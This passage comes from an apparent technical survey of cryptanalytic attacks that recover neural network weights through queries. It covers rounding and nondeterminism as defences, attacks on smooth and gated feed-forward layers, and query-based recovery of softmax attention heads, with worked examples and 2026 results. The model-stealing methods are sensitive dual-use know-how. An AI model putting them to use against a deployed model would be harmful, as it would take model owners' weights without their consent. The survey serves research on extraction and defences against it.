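Production models commonly use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and some use 4-bit ones. One common 8-bit format has only four significant bits, so it can represent only seven values between 1 and 2. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Software attaches a scale factor to each block of such numbers, and the hardware usually adds up the products of these numbers at higher precision.

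How rounding affects an attack depends on what the owner rounds. If they round only the stored weights, the network is still an ordinary ReLU network, and the attacker wants the rounded weights. In a 2026 MIT course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested the 2020 attack on small networks with rounded weights. The attack still worked almost perfectly with 16-bit weights but failed with 8-bit ones.

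Rounding during the computation is a bigger problem for the attacker, because it turns each straight piece of the function into a series of tiny steps. Abad and colleagues measured the effect on their one-hidden-layer networks, using the same precision for the target's computation and for the differences the attack computes. The table gives their median results for networks trained on MNIST. The error is the largest error in any of the neuron's weights or its bias, after scaling its weight vector to length 1.

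| | 64-bit | 32-bit | float16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron crossings clean enough to use | 99% | 97% | 1.1% |
| Error with the 2020 method | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0041 | 0.22 |
| Error using all outputs and a short fixed step | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0008 | 0.22 |
| Error using all outputs and the longest step that seemed safe | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.049 | 0.25 |

At float16, almost no crossings were usable. The few that remained gave weights of little use, with the median recovered direction about 50 degrees from the true one under both the 2020 method and the short fixed step. Bfloat16 would probably be worse because it has three fewer significant bits than float16.

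Longer steps made the 64-bit results far more accurate but the 32-bit results worse. Before lengthening a step, the attack checks whether the new endpoint still seems to be in the same linear region. At 64 bits, none of the 14,400 steps that Abad and colleagues checked had crossed a boundary. At 32 bits, 44% of the accepted steps in trained networks had crossed one, because rounding errors hid the change in slope. So in practice, the attacker may not be able to use the full distance between two boundaries.

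At 32 bits, combining all ten outputs made the recovered direction 18 times more accurate in trained networks than reading one output. But even an error of 0.0008 leaves only about three accurate decimal places after the first layer, and solving the equations for later layers would quickly lose them.

### Is rounding the answers enough?

An owner can also run the model in 64-bit arithmetic and round only the final outputs. Noman and colleagues tested this by rounding each output to the nearest multiple of 2^(1−N) for several values of N. They ran the 2020 attack nine times on three small networks. It succeeded eight times at N = 64 and never at N = 32, even though rounding at N = 32 changed the outputs by only about one part in 10¹⁰ on average.

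One attack takes the longest step it can without crossing a boundary. Suppose an oracle rounds to the nearest 0.001 and the true slope is 2. Two queries 0.0002 apart will usually return the same answer, which gives no useful estimate of the slope. Two queries 0.2 apart return answers that differ by about 0.4, with a rounding error of at most 0.001, so the attacker can find the slope to within 0.25%.

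The attack lengthens each step until the output has changed by at least 64 rounding intervals, if there is room. It estimates the slope in every input direction at many points and compares the estimates at neighbouring points. The differences reveal the weights of the neurons that switch between those points. The attack then groups similar differences and takes the median of each group to reduce the error.

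On two networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, the new attack succeeded in all six runs at N = 20 and above, five at N = 18, and one at N = 16. It failed at N = 14 and below. A run counted as a success if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is a generous standard. The best copies at N = 32 had errors of about 0.01%, while those at N = 20 had errors of up to 10%. The researchers also report preliminary successes on a network with two hidden layers at N = 16 and even N = 8, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

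As the paper's title suggests, very fine rounding offers little protection. But rounding at N = 16 stopped five of the six attacks while changing the outputs by only about five parts in a million. Between 1 and 2, ordinary bfloat16 outputs are 256 times further apart than outputs rounded at N = 16. A better attack could succeed at lower precision, but an owner who serves a model in 16-bit arithmetic may already have more protection than this experiment tested.

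Hasan and Vassilev found that a longer step also overcomes rounding in smooth FFNs. They measured their attack's accuracy as the average absolute cosine between the recovered and true weight directions, where 1 is perfect. With a fixed step, rounding the outputs or adding Gaussian noise greatly reduced this accuracy. Choosing a better step restored it to 0.919 under rounding and 0.908 under noise, compared with 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU with clean outputs.

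The formulas above show why the step size matters so much. Suppose the oracle rounds to four decimal places and f″ is about 1. With a step of 0.01, the estimate of f″ can be off by up to 2 from rounding alone. With a step of 0.22, the rounding and approximation errors total less than 0.01 if f⁗ is also about 1.

However, the attack by Hasan and Vassilev tolerates much larger errors than a layer-by-layer attack does. An alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees. Their method can start from such rough directions because it fits the FFN's remaining parameters by training. An attacker who wanted to use the recovered weights to solve for another layer would need those weights to be far more accurate.

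Finite precision can also weaken a defence. The proof behind the protected cipher networks of Gerault and colleagues assumes exact real numbers. In floating-point arithmetic, the step that should turn inputs into bits fails to convert certain inputs, and an attacker can use them to recover key material. Such inputs exist in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit formats, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem.

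### Answers that change between identical queries

A server may return different answers to the same query even if nobody adds noise on purpose, because the order of additions affects floating-point results. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again after rounding, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

Servers process requests from many users in batches, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) demonstrates the effect with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model. Given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, the model produced 80 different completions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. After the researchers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order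 of operations, all 1,000 completions were identical, though generation was slower.

The text changes only when rounding reverses the order of two nearly equal logits, so the logits probably varied more often than the completions did. The three outputs that an extraction attack uses to compute a second difference may therefore come from slightly different calculations.

An attacker can reduce random errors by repeating each query and averaging the answers. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the number of repetitions needed grows with the square of the reduction in error, so a hundred repetitions reduce the typical error to a tenth. Improving from bfloat16 to 32-bit accuracy requires an error 2^16 times smaller, and therefore 2^32, or about 4 billion, repetitions of every query. Reaching 64-bit accuracy would take 2^90 repetitions.

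Repeating a query doesn't help against deterministic rounding, because the oracle always returns the same rounded answer for the same input. Adding random noise before the rounding can help the attacker. If the true output is 0.3 and the oracle rounds to whole numbers, the answer is always 0. If the oracle first adds random noise spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, 30% of the answers are 1, and the average of all the answers approaches 0.3 as the attacker repeats the query.

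Variation from batching is less useful, because the server may switch between only a few results with similar rounding errors, so their average can still be wrong. An owner who adds noise can also compute it from the input and a secret key, so that identical queries always receive identical noise. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different inputs, which works only while they stay within one linear region of a ReLU network, or close enough together that a smooth function's curvature barely changes.

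## Do smooth activations such as GELU prevent extraction?

An attack on a ReLU network works by finding the sharp bend where a neuron switches on or off. Most transformers use smoother activations, usually GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z).

| z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
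|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0.0000 | −0.0005 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.731 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0000 | 9.9995 |

The slope of a smooth activation such as GELU never jumps, so its neurons have no critical points like those of ReLU neurons. With a step of 0.001, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 gives a second difference of 0.001 at its critical point. A GELU neuron with the same weight gives about 0.0000008 at z = 0, and nearly the same value at nearby inputs. Researchers therefore expected the ReLU attacks to work on other piecewise linear activations, but not on smooth ones.

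A smooth neuron is curved across a range of inputs, and that curvature depends on its weights. In 2026, researchers published two ways to use this curvature for extraction. One is to search for inputs where a single neuron is curved and the rest are nearly linear. The other is to measure the combined curvature of all the neurons and then separate their contributions.

### Finding one curved neuron at a time

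The attack by Asselineau and colleagues (CRYPTO 2026) uses the fact that many smooth activations are almost linear outside a narrow range. It compares neighbouring linear regions and measures second and higher derivatives.

The linear zones of a neuron that computes GELU(3x₁ − x₂) reveal its weights. Where 3x₁ − x₂ is above about 5, the output is practically equal to it, so the slopes along x₁ and x₂ are 3 and −1. Where it is below about −5, both slopes are practically zero. Subtracting the second pair of slopes from the first gives (3, −1), the neuron's signature. Other neurons don't affect the result as long as each stays in the same linear zone for both measurements, because their slopes then cancel.

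This comparison fails for a sigmoid neuron, whose output is flat on both sides, near 0 and near 1. The attacker has to measure inside the curved zone instead. If only one neuron is curved there, the second derivative with respect to inputs i and k is

c · φ″(z) · wᵢ · wₖ

where φ is the activation, z is the neuron's sum and c is its influence on the output. For weights of 3 and −1, the second derivative along x₁ and the mixed one are in the ratio 9 to −3, so the second weight is −1/3 of the first. If φ″ happens to be zero, as it is for a sigmoid at z = 0, the third derivative gives the same information.

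The attack recovers both weights and biases for GELU, SiLU, sigmoid, SELU (linear for positive inputs, levelling off for negative ones) and other activations. Asselineau and colleagues found that signatures are easier to recover for several of these activations than for ReLU. One reason may be that the attacker can use any input in the curved region instead of having to find an exact boundary.

A smooth neuron also reveals its scale, unlike a ReLU neuron. Halving a GELU neuron's incoming weights and doubling its outgoing ones would change its contribution, for example from GELU(2) ≈ 1.95 to 2 · GELU(1) ≈ 1.68. The attacker therefore has to find the true scale, but can measure it from the width of the curved zone in input space, which halves when the incoming weights double.

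Finding a neuron's sign remains a problem because GELU and SiLU both satisfy f(z) = z + f(−z) for any z. Flipping the sign changes the neuron's output only by a linear function, which has no curvature, so curvature measurements can't detect the flip. Shi and Fu credit Asselineau and colleagues with defining this class of "affine-symmetric" activations and analysing the sign ambiguity they cause. The ambiguity is harmless with a sigmoid because sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), so the next layer can compensate by reversing a weight and adjusting its bias.

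Keeping the activation function secret doesn't help the owner much either, since Asselineau and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify it. One possible clue is the shape of the curvature. GELU's second derivative has a positive peak at z = 0 and a negative dip on each side that is 13.5% as deep as the peak is high, compared with 7.4% for SiLU. These ratios don't depend on the neuron's weights or its influence on the output, so an attacker who can measure one neuron's curvature accurately could distinguish the two functions. But the attacker still has to know the number and width of the layers, according to Shen and colleagues.

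This approach requires isolating one neuron, which can be hard in a wide layer but may become possible with much larger inputs. Suppose a layer has 10,000 GELU neurons whose sums vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary inputs. Almost all of the sums are then in the curved zone between −3 and 3 at the same time. If the biases are small, multiplying the inputs by 1,000 leaves about 24 neurons in that zone on average. Multiplying by 100,000 reduces the average to 0.24, so the attacker can find inputs where only one neuron is in the zone.

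But the outputs may grow by the same factor, and rounding errors with them. Near 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.008 apart, while GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17. The attacker could still compare slopes over long distances, but would measure the details of the curve very poorly. This rough calculation fits a criticism in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that the attack requires high numerical precision and may recover only some of the parameters.

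Zhang and colleagues found a way to attack smooth networks at much lower precision, but only in privacy-preserving machine learning, where a server runs a model on data it can't read. Such systems often represent numbers as integers of limited size, and a sum that exceeds the maximum wraps around, as an odometer goes from 999 to 000. The wraparound makes the output jump even if the activation is smooth, and the attacker can use these jumps to find the weights. In experiments on eight CIFAR-10 networks and eight expansive ones, Zhang and colleagues recovered every parameter of the expansive networks with smooth, unbounded activations. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic doesn't wrap around, so the attack doesn't apply to a model served in the usual way.

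### Other activations, with raw outputs or labels

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks with Various Activation Functions* (Qi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents attacks on networks that use ReLU, PReLU, Leaky ReLU, HardTanh, ELU or the step function. The attacks cover both raw-output and hard-label access, with separate procedures for different kinds of activation.

HardTanh cuts off its input at −1 and 1, so each neuron has two parallel boundaries, and an attacker can use the distance between them to find the size of the neuron's weights. A step function, by contrast, returns only 0 or 1, so the attacker has no slope to measure.

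ELU is the closest of the group to GELU. In its usual form, it returns z for positive inputs and e^z − 1 for negative ones. Its slope is continuous, but its curvature jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0, so each neuron still has an exact switching point. GELU and SiLU have no such point. Qi and colleagues' list doesn't include either one, so their hard-label results don't show that labels alone are enough to extract a network with the activations common in transformers.

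Qi and colleagues also discuss whether mixing several activations in one network could improve security. Mixing could complicate an attack, but the identification method of Asselineau and colleagues could undermine a defense that relies on hiding which neuron uses which function.

### Separating all the neurons at once

Hasan and Vassilev attack a plain two-layer FFN, W₂ · φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, at inputs where many neurons are in the curved part of their activation function at once, so they don't need to isolate a neuron.

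Massimo Fornasier, Jan Vybíral and Ingrid Daubechies showed how to recover the weights of shallow networks from approximate first and second derivatives. Later work by Fornasier and others extended the approach to deep smooth networks and to shallow ones with many more neurons than inputs. Hasan and Vassilev then applied the approach to trained transformer FFNs that the attacker can only query.

An FFN returns a list of numbers. The attacker chooses a weight for each one and adds them up, which gives a single number s(x). The Hessian of s is the square table of its second derivatives, with one entry for each pair of inputs. For this kind of FFN, it equals

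H = Σⱼ aⱼ φ″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

Here wⱼ contains neuron j's incoming weights, bⱼ is its bias, and aⱼ is its influence on the weighted total. In the table wⱼwⱼᵀ, the entry for inputs i and k is the neuron's i-th weight times its k-th weight. For the weights (3, −1), the table's rows are (9, −3) and (−3, 1).

If the attacker weights the outputs differently, every aⱼ can change, and if they move to another input x, every φ″ can change. The matrices wⱼwⱼᵀ stay the same, so each Hessian is a different weighted sum of them.

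For example, suppose an FFN has two inputs and two hidden neurons, with weights (3, −1) and (1, 2). The second neuron's table has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). One set of output weights gives the sum of the two tables, and another gives twice the first table minus the second.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian A | 10, −1 | −1, 5 |
| Hessian B | 17, −8 | −8, −2 |

The attacker can't recover the neurons from Hessian A alone, because neurons with weights of about (3.16, −0.32) and (0, 2.21) would also produce it. With both Hessians, the attacker can look for a combination B + tA that contains only one neuron. Its rows are multiples of each other, so its determinant is zero. The determinant of B + tA is 49(t − 1)(t + 2), which is zero when t is 1 or −2. Setting t = 1 gives the rows (27, −9) and (−9, 3), which are multiples of one neuron's direction, (3, −1). Setting t = −2 gives (−3,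 −6) and (−6, −12), which are multiples of the other neuron's direction, (1, 2).

This shortcut doesn't work when there are more hidden neurons than inputs. Hasan and Vassilev's FFNs had 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons, so they used a numerical search called joint factorization. The search starts with 128 random directions and estimates how much each contributes to each Hessian. It then adjusts the directions and contributions together to reduce the mismatch with the measured Hessians. Hasan and Vassilev ran the search from three random starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. An attacker can calculate this mismatch without knowing the true weights.

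They estimated the Hessians from second differences. This takes one query at the central input, two for each of the d input coordinates, and four for each pair of coordinates, for a total of 2d² + 1. With d = 64, that is 8,193 queries. Each answer contains all 64 outputs, so the attacker can compute 16 Hessians from the same answers by weighting the outputs in 16 different ways. Measuring each Hessian separately would have taken 131,088 queries.

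At least five Hessians are necessary, because four give fewer equations than unknowns. Each Hessian is symmetric, so it has 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 independent entries, and each entry gives one equation. The unknowns are the 128 directions, which have 63 degrees of freedom each, and another 128 contributions for every Hessian. Four Hessians therefore give 8,320 equations for 8,576 unknowns, while five give 10,400 equations for 8,704 unknowns.

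In practice, five would probably not have been enough. The table shows results for one GELU model and one SiLU model. Alignment is again the average absolute cosine between recovered and true directions. Random directions, matched as favourably as possible, would score about 0.3 by a rough calculation.

| Hessians | GELU alignment | GELU directions at 0.90 or above | SiLU alignment | SiLU directions at 0.90 or above |
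|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.529 | 0% | 0.523 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.843 | 66% | 0.754 | 36% |
| 16 | 0.920 | 87% | 0.943 | 92% |
| 32 | 0.933 | 88% | 0.963 | 95% |

With four Hessians, the search could match the measurements closely while finding the wrong directions, so the attacker can't conclude from a small mismatch that the attack has worked. With eight, a numerical test indicated that there was no other solution near the true one, but small measurement errors could still cause large errors in the directions. Using sixteen Hessians instead of eight reduced this sensitivity by a factor of three to four.

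### How much of the FFN did they recover?

Hasan and Vassilev trained six small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, three with GELU and three with SiLU. The models had four blocks each and an accuracy of about 79%. The attacks normally targeted the FFN in the last block. The average alignments given earlier, 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, come from these models with 16 Hessians. When the researchers attacked all four blocks of one GELU model, alignment ranged from 0.889 to 0.939.

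These directions approximate the weights well, but not exactly. At an alignment of 0.92, the error is about 40% of the length of the weight vector.

More precise answers wouldn't have helped much. For one GELU model, using exact Hessians, which require access an attacker wouldn't have, raised the alignment only from 0.920 to 0.934. Most of the remaining error must come from the factorization or from too little variety in the measurements. For example, a neuron whose sum z is about 1.41 or −1.41 at some input contributes nothing to any Hessian taken there, because GELU's second derivative is zero at those values. Measuring around a second input would probably reveal the neuron, but would take another 8,193 queries.

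To build a working copy, Hasan and Vassilev fixed the recovered directions and trained the other 8,512 of the FFN's 16,576 parameters, which were each neuron's scale and sign, the biases and the whole second matrix. They used 12,000 more queries, with inputs that occur naturally when the model processes images, and then put the FFN back into the original classifier. The modified classifier chose the same class as the original on 92.8% of test images for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. Its accuracy was 1.24 percentage points lower for GELU and 0.57 lower for SiLU.

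It isn't clear how much the recovered directions contributed to this agreement. The rest of the classifier was still the original, including the other three FFNs and the residual connection that carries information past the replaced FFN. Training alone could also account for much of the agreement, because a network with a random, fixed first layer can often learn a useful function through its second layer. Isolating the value of the recovered directions would require training one copy with random directions and another with directions free to change, using the same 12,000 answers. The researchers report neither comparison. The alignment scores are therefore much better evidence of extraction than the 92% agreement.

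The attack also depends on block-level access, which lets the attacker supply inputs after the layer normalization that precedes the FFN. The attacker must know the FFN's dimensions, activation and position in the model.

### What happens at the width of a language model?

At a width of 4,096, which is common in smaller language models, one set of measurements would take 2 × 4,096² + 1 = 33,554,433 queries. At 16,384, the width of Llama 3.1 405B, it would take about 537 million. These counts are large, but they grow no faster than the number of weights. The first matrix of a plain FFN with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 hidden neurons contains 67 million weights, so one set of measurements would take about one query for every two weights.

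The minimum number of Hessians would also stay small, at nine for this FFN by the same count of equations and unknowns, compared with five in the experiment. The attacker wouldn't need to store every answer, since they could add each one to the 16 weighted totals as it arrived.

The factorization is more doubtful. Each step of the search would take about 500,000 times as much arithmetic as in the experiment, which is within reach of a well-equipped attacker. But the search would have to find 16,384 directions at once, and it can get stuck in solutions that fit the data fairly well but are wrong. Nobody has shown that it succeeds at close to that size. Even with 128 neurons, it left about one in eight GELU directions below an alignment of 0.90.

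### Gated feed-forward networks

Many modern language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, don't use a plain FFN. They use a gated one, which computes

W_o · (φ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry. Each hidden unit therefore has two sets of incoming weights. One produces a "gate" sum that passes through the activation, and the other produces a "value" sum that doesn't. The version with SiLU is called SwiGLU, and the version with GELU is called GeGLU.

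The multiplication breaks the assumptions of both attacks described above. When the gate sum is large and positive, SiLU returns almost the same number, so the unit's output is roughly the product of two linear functions. That product is curved, so the attacker has no linear zone to use on that side. In the Hessian, each unit contributes products of its gate weights with themselves and with its value weights, but joint factorization allows for only one kind of product. According to Shi and Fu, the networks that Asselineau and colleagues analysed don't include gated units, and Hasan and Vassilev leave them to future work.

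Shi and Fu designed a separate attack for gated FFNs without biases, the form used in the models they tested. The Hessian never contains a unit's value weights multiplied by themselves, so any term made from a single set of weights comes from a gate. The attack searches for these terms to find candidate gate directions.

It then compares the FFN's outputs for inputs x and −x. Without biases, negating the input negates both the gate sum and the value sum. Suppose a unit has a value sum of 3 at x and an output weight of 1. The table shows its SwiGLU output for two gate sums that differ only in sign.

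| Gate sum at x | Output at x | Output at −x | Half their sum | Half their difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.28 | 0.72 | 3.00 | 2.28 |
| −2 | −0.72 | −5.28 | −3.00 | 2.28 |

Half the difference is the same in both rows, so the attacker can use it to find the sizes of the gate weights and the value and output weights without knowing the gate's sign. They separate these quantities by comparing very small inputs with very large ones, because half the difference grows with the square of the gate weights' size for small inputs and in direct proportion to it for large inputs. Half the sum then gives the sign. With thousands of units, the attacker sees only their combined output, but half the sum depends linearly on the unknown signs, so they can estimate all the signs together by least squares.

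Shi and Fu tested the attack on FFNs taken from open language models. For six Qwen layers running in high precision, they covered all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. The median relative error of the copies' outputs was between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁶. They also covered all 1,152 inputs and outputs of a Gemma FFN. For a Llama FFN, they found all 8,192 gate directions in a reduced problem with 256 inputs.

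These results are much larger and more accurate than those for the plain FFNs in the small vision transformers, so neither smoothness nor gating seems to protect an FFN whose inputs and outputs the attacker can access directly. Lower precision made the copies worse. In four tests with 16-bit or 32-bit formats, the median error was between 0.3% and 4.6%, and none of the copies matched every stored weight.

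## Can the weights of softmax attention be recovered?

Attention, the other main part of a transformer block, combines information from different positions. Its softmax is smooth, and each position's weight depends on every token in the input, so attacks that isolate one neuron's bend or curve don't directly apply. But an attacker with block-level access can choose how many vectors to send, and softmax is easy to undo with only one or two vectors.

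### Recovering a single head

Transformers usually run several copies of attention side by side, each with its own weights. Each copy is a "head". Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, start with one head that returns a single number. Its input X is a list of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, each a vector of d numbers. The head computes

f(X) = p₁(x₁ · v) + p₂(x₂ · v) + … + p_N(x_N · v)

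where v is a list of d weights and xᵢ · v is the value of token i. The attention weights p₁ to p_N come from applying softmax to the scores

sᵢ = xᵢᵀ W x_N

which compare each token with the last one through a d × d matrix W. Softmax sets pᵢ to e^sᵢ divided by the sum of all these exponentials. The attacker wants to find v and W.

In a transformer, W is the product of the head's key and query matrices, and v combines its value matrix with later output weights. The attacker can't separate these factors, since doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves W unchanged. More generally, Henry (2026) points out in *On the Identifiability of Transformer Self-Attention* that continuous families of weight matrices compute the same function. Any factors with the right product are enough for functional equivalence.

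The attacker begins with one-token inputs. Softmax always gives a lone token a weight of 1, so the output is x · v, whatever W is. The attacker can get one entry of v by sending a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and all of v with d such queries.

With two tokens, the output is p(x₁ · v) + (1 − p)(x₂ · v). The attacker knows both values by now, so they can solve for p. The definition of softmax then gives

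ln(p/(1 − p)) = s₁ − s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)ᵀ W x₂

The attacker chose x₁ and x₂, so this is a linear equation in the entries of W.

For example, suppose d = 2 and the attacker has learned from the one-token queries that v = (2, 0). The attacker then sends two inputs that both end in the token (0, 1), which has a value of 0. The first token in each input has a value of 2.

| First token | Last token | Output | p | Equation |
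|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.75 | W₁₂ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | W₁₂ + W₂₂ = 0 |

So W₂₂ is about −1.10. The attacker couldn't have measured W₂₂ on its own using the tokens (0, 2) and (0, 1), because both have a value of 0, which makes the output 0 for any p. Two more queries ending in (1, 0) give the other column of W.

The attack takes d queries to recover v and d² to recover W, one for each unknown number. For a head with 4,096 inputs, that is about 16.8 million queries. It fails only if every entry of v is zero, in which case the head returns zero regardless of W.

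### Why this is easier than extracting a ReLU network

Bhattamishra and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that attention is so much easier to recover than a ReLU network with one hidden layer, since both consist of a matrix, a vector and a simple nonlinear function. The main difference is that every ReLU neuron has its own nonlinearity, and the oracle returns only their combined effect. The attacker therefore has to search for inputs where one neuron switches on or off, then work out its sign.

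A single head passes all of W through one softmax. With two tokens, softmax becomes a sigmoid, which gives a different p for every score difference. The attacker can therefore invert it at any input where the two tokens have different values, without searching for a critical point. The attacker also doesn't have to recover the sign separately, because p is above one half exactly when the score difference is positive. With one-token inputs, the output doesn't depend on W, so the attacker can find v first.

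As with ReLU networks, being able to choose the inputs helps the attacker a great deal. Proofs that an attacker can learn attention from random examples generally need extra assumptions about the data or the training process.

### Fewer queries for low-rank heads

The key and query matrices usually project each token down to a much shorter vector. Bhattamishra and colleagues give 128 as a typical length for these vectors in models with a width of 4,096 or 8,192. The product W then has rank at most 128, so all of its rows are combinations of the same 128 rows. At a width of 4,096, W has 16.8 million entries, but about a million numbers are enough to describe it.

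An attacker can use this structure to avoid measuring every entry. For example, if a 2 × 2 matrix has rank 1, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 at the bottom left, the last entry must be 6.

For a larger head, the attacker picks two random vectors a and b and sends the tokens a + b and b. The output gives aᵀWb, a number that depends on every entry of W. After enough measurements, the attacker looks for the matrix that fits them all and has the smallest sum of singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and a matrix of rank r has only r nonzero ones. This search finds W with high probability, by a theorem from compressed sensing.

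The number of queries is O(rd) for a head of rank r, instead of O(d²). The proof doesn't specify the constant factor, so the saving at r = 128 and d = 4,096 could be well below d/r = 32.

### Noisy answers and yes-or-no answers

The formula ln(p/(1 − p)) is very sensitive to errors in p when p is close to 0 or 1. If the attacker's estimate of p is too high by 0.0009, the estimated score difference is wrong by 0.004 when the true p is 0.5, but by 2.3 when it is 0.999. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid this by scaling the tokens so that the score difference stays between −0.5 and 0.5. This keeps p between 0.38 and 0.62, where the error in the score difference is at most five times the error in p.

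To choose the scale, the attacker needs an upper bound B on the size of W, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The nonzero entries of v must also be at least some minimum size μ, because the attacker divides by them. The attack then recovers W to within a total error of ε, still with d² + d queries, if each answer is accurate to roughly

με/(80B²d)

With d = 4,096, B = 10, μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the oracle's answers must be accurate to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A 64-bit oracle can provide that accuracy, but a 32-bit one generally can't.

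This is a worst-case guarantee, and an attack on a single head may work with much coarser answers in practice. In the worked example, rounding an output near 1.5 to bfloat16 changes it by at most 0.004, which would change the estimate of W₁₂ by about 0.01, or 1%. Unlike a ReLU attack, this attack can use two tokens with very different values, so it doesn't depend on tiny differences between outputs. The calculation covers only rounding of the final output. A model that also rounds its scores would add further errors.

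The attack can work even when the oracle returns only whether the output is positive. To find one entry of W, the attacker varies the two tokens together so that their score difference stays fixed and the output changes sign exactly once. The attacker then locates the sign change by binary search and calculates the entry from its position. This requires every entry of v to be safely away from zero, and it reveals only the direction of v, since multiplying v by a positive number never changes the sign of the output.

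Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this attack needs only a polynomial number of queries, but their bound grows at least as fast as d⁶. Most of the queries in that bound are used to estimate v by averaging the outputs for random one-token inputs. An attacker could probably avoid most of them by using repeated halving to find the ratios between v's entries as well.

### Different heads that compute the same function

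A multi-head layer adds up the outputs of several heads. In the same simplified form, each head h has its own matrix W_h and vector v_h, and the attacker sees only the total.

If two heads have the same W, an attacker cannot tell from any query how much each contributes to the output. Suppose tokens are single numbers and both heads have W = ln 3. For the tokens 2 and 1, the score difference is (2 − 1) × ln 3 × 1, so both heads give the first token a weight of 0.75. The weighted average of the tokens is 1.75. Each head multiplies this by its own v, so their combined output depends only on the sum of the two v's.

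| v in head 1 | v in head 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.25 + 1.75 = 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.5 + 3.5 = 7 |
| 5 | −1 | 8.75 − 1.75 = 7 |

The three layers agree on every other input too, because only the sum of the two v's matters. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that queries can't always determine the parameters of multi-head attention. They also show that if each head works in its own subspace at right angles to the others, the parameters are unique apart from the order of the heads. An attacker who knew those subspaces could extract the heads one at a time. But trained heads have no obvious reason to be arranged this way, and an attacker wouldn't normally know the subspaces.

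An attacker who wants a functionally equivalent copy can ignore the ambiguity. In the example, a single head with W = ln 3 and v = 4 would give the same outputs as either pair. In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) use this idea to define a canonical representation, in which they merge all heads that have the same W, add up their v's, and drop any merged head whose total is zero. They prove that two layers have the same canonical representation if and only if they return the same output for every three-token input. Trained heads probably very rarely have exactly the same W, so the canonical representation would usually be the full list of heads.

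In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) also recover a canonical representative, using a polynomial-time algorithm. They describe their work as the first attack on multi-head attention. In an end-to-end test with finite precision, they extracted a layer with six heads and a token dimension of 8 to an accuracy of 2^-51, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. This layer has 432 parameters when written as one W and one v per head.

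### Separating the heads

The attacker can no longer solve for p when there are several heads, because each head has its own p and the output mixes them. Kim and Kim, whose paper appeared in the same month as Wang and colleagues' attack, separate the heads by repeating a token.

They choose two vectors u and q and send an input made of q + u followed by m copies of q. In head h, the first token's score is higher than the others by uᵀW_h q. Let r_h be e raised to that power. The first token then gets a weight of r_h/(m + r_h). Its value is also higher than the others, by c_h = u · v_h. Subtracting the output for q alone leaves

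R(m) = Σ_h c_h r_h/(m + r_h)

which has one fraction for each head. The attacker measures R(m) for different numbers of copies and works out the fractions. Suppose there are two heads and the measurements are as follows.

| Copies of q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(m) | 1.75 | 1.267 | 1 | 0.829 |

A sum of two such fractions has the form (am + b)/(m² + em + g), with four unknown coefficients. Four exact measurements determine them, giving (5m + 9)/(m² + 4m + 3). The denominator factors into (m + 1)(m + 3), so r is 1 for one head and 3 for the other. Splitting the expression gives 2/(m + 1) + 3/(m + 3), so c is 2 for the first head and 1 for the second. Taking logarithms of r gives score differences of 0 and 1.10. With H heads, this step takes 2H measurements.

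The attacker repeats this for many choices of u and q, but each result is an unordered list, so the attacker can't tell which numbers in different lists belong to the same head. To match them, Kim and Kim also test sums of the chosen vectors. Suppose the score differences are 0 and 1.1 for one choice of u, and 2 and 5 for another. If the sum of the two choices gives 2 and 6.1, then 0 belongs with 2 and 1.1 belongs with 5. The other pairing would have given 5 and 3.1. Once every list is in the same order, the attacker finds each W_h and v_h by solving linear equations.

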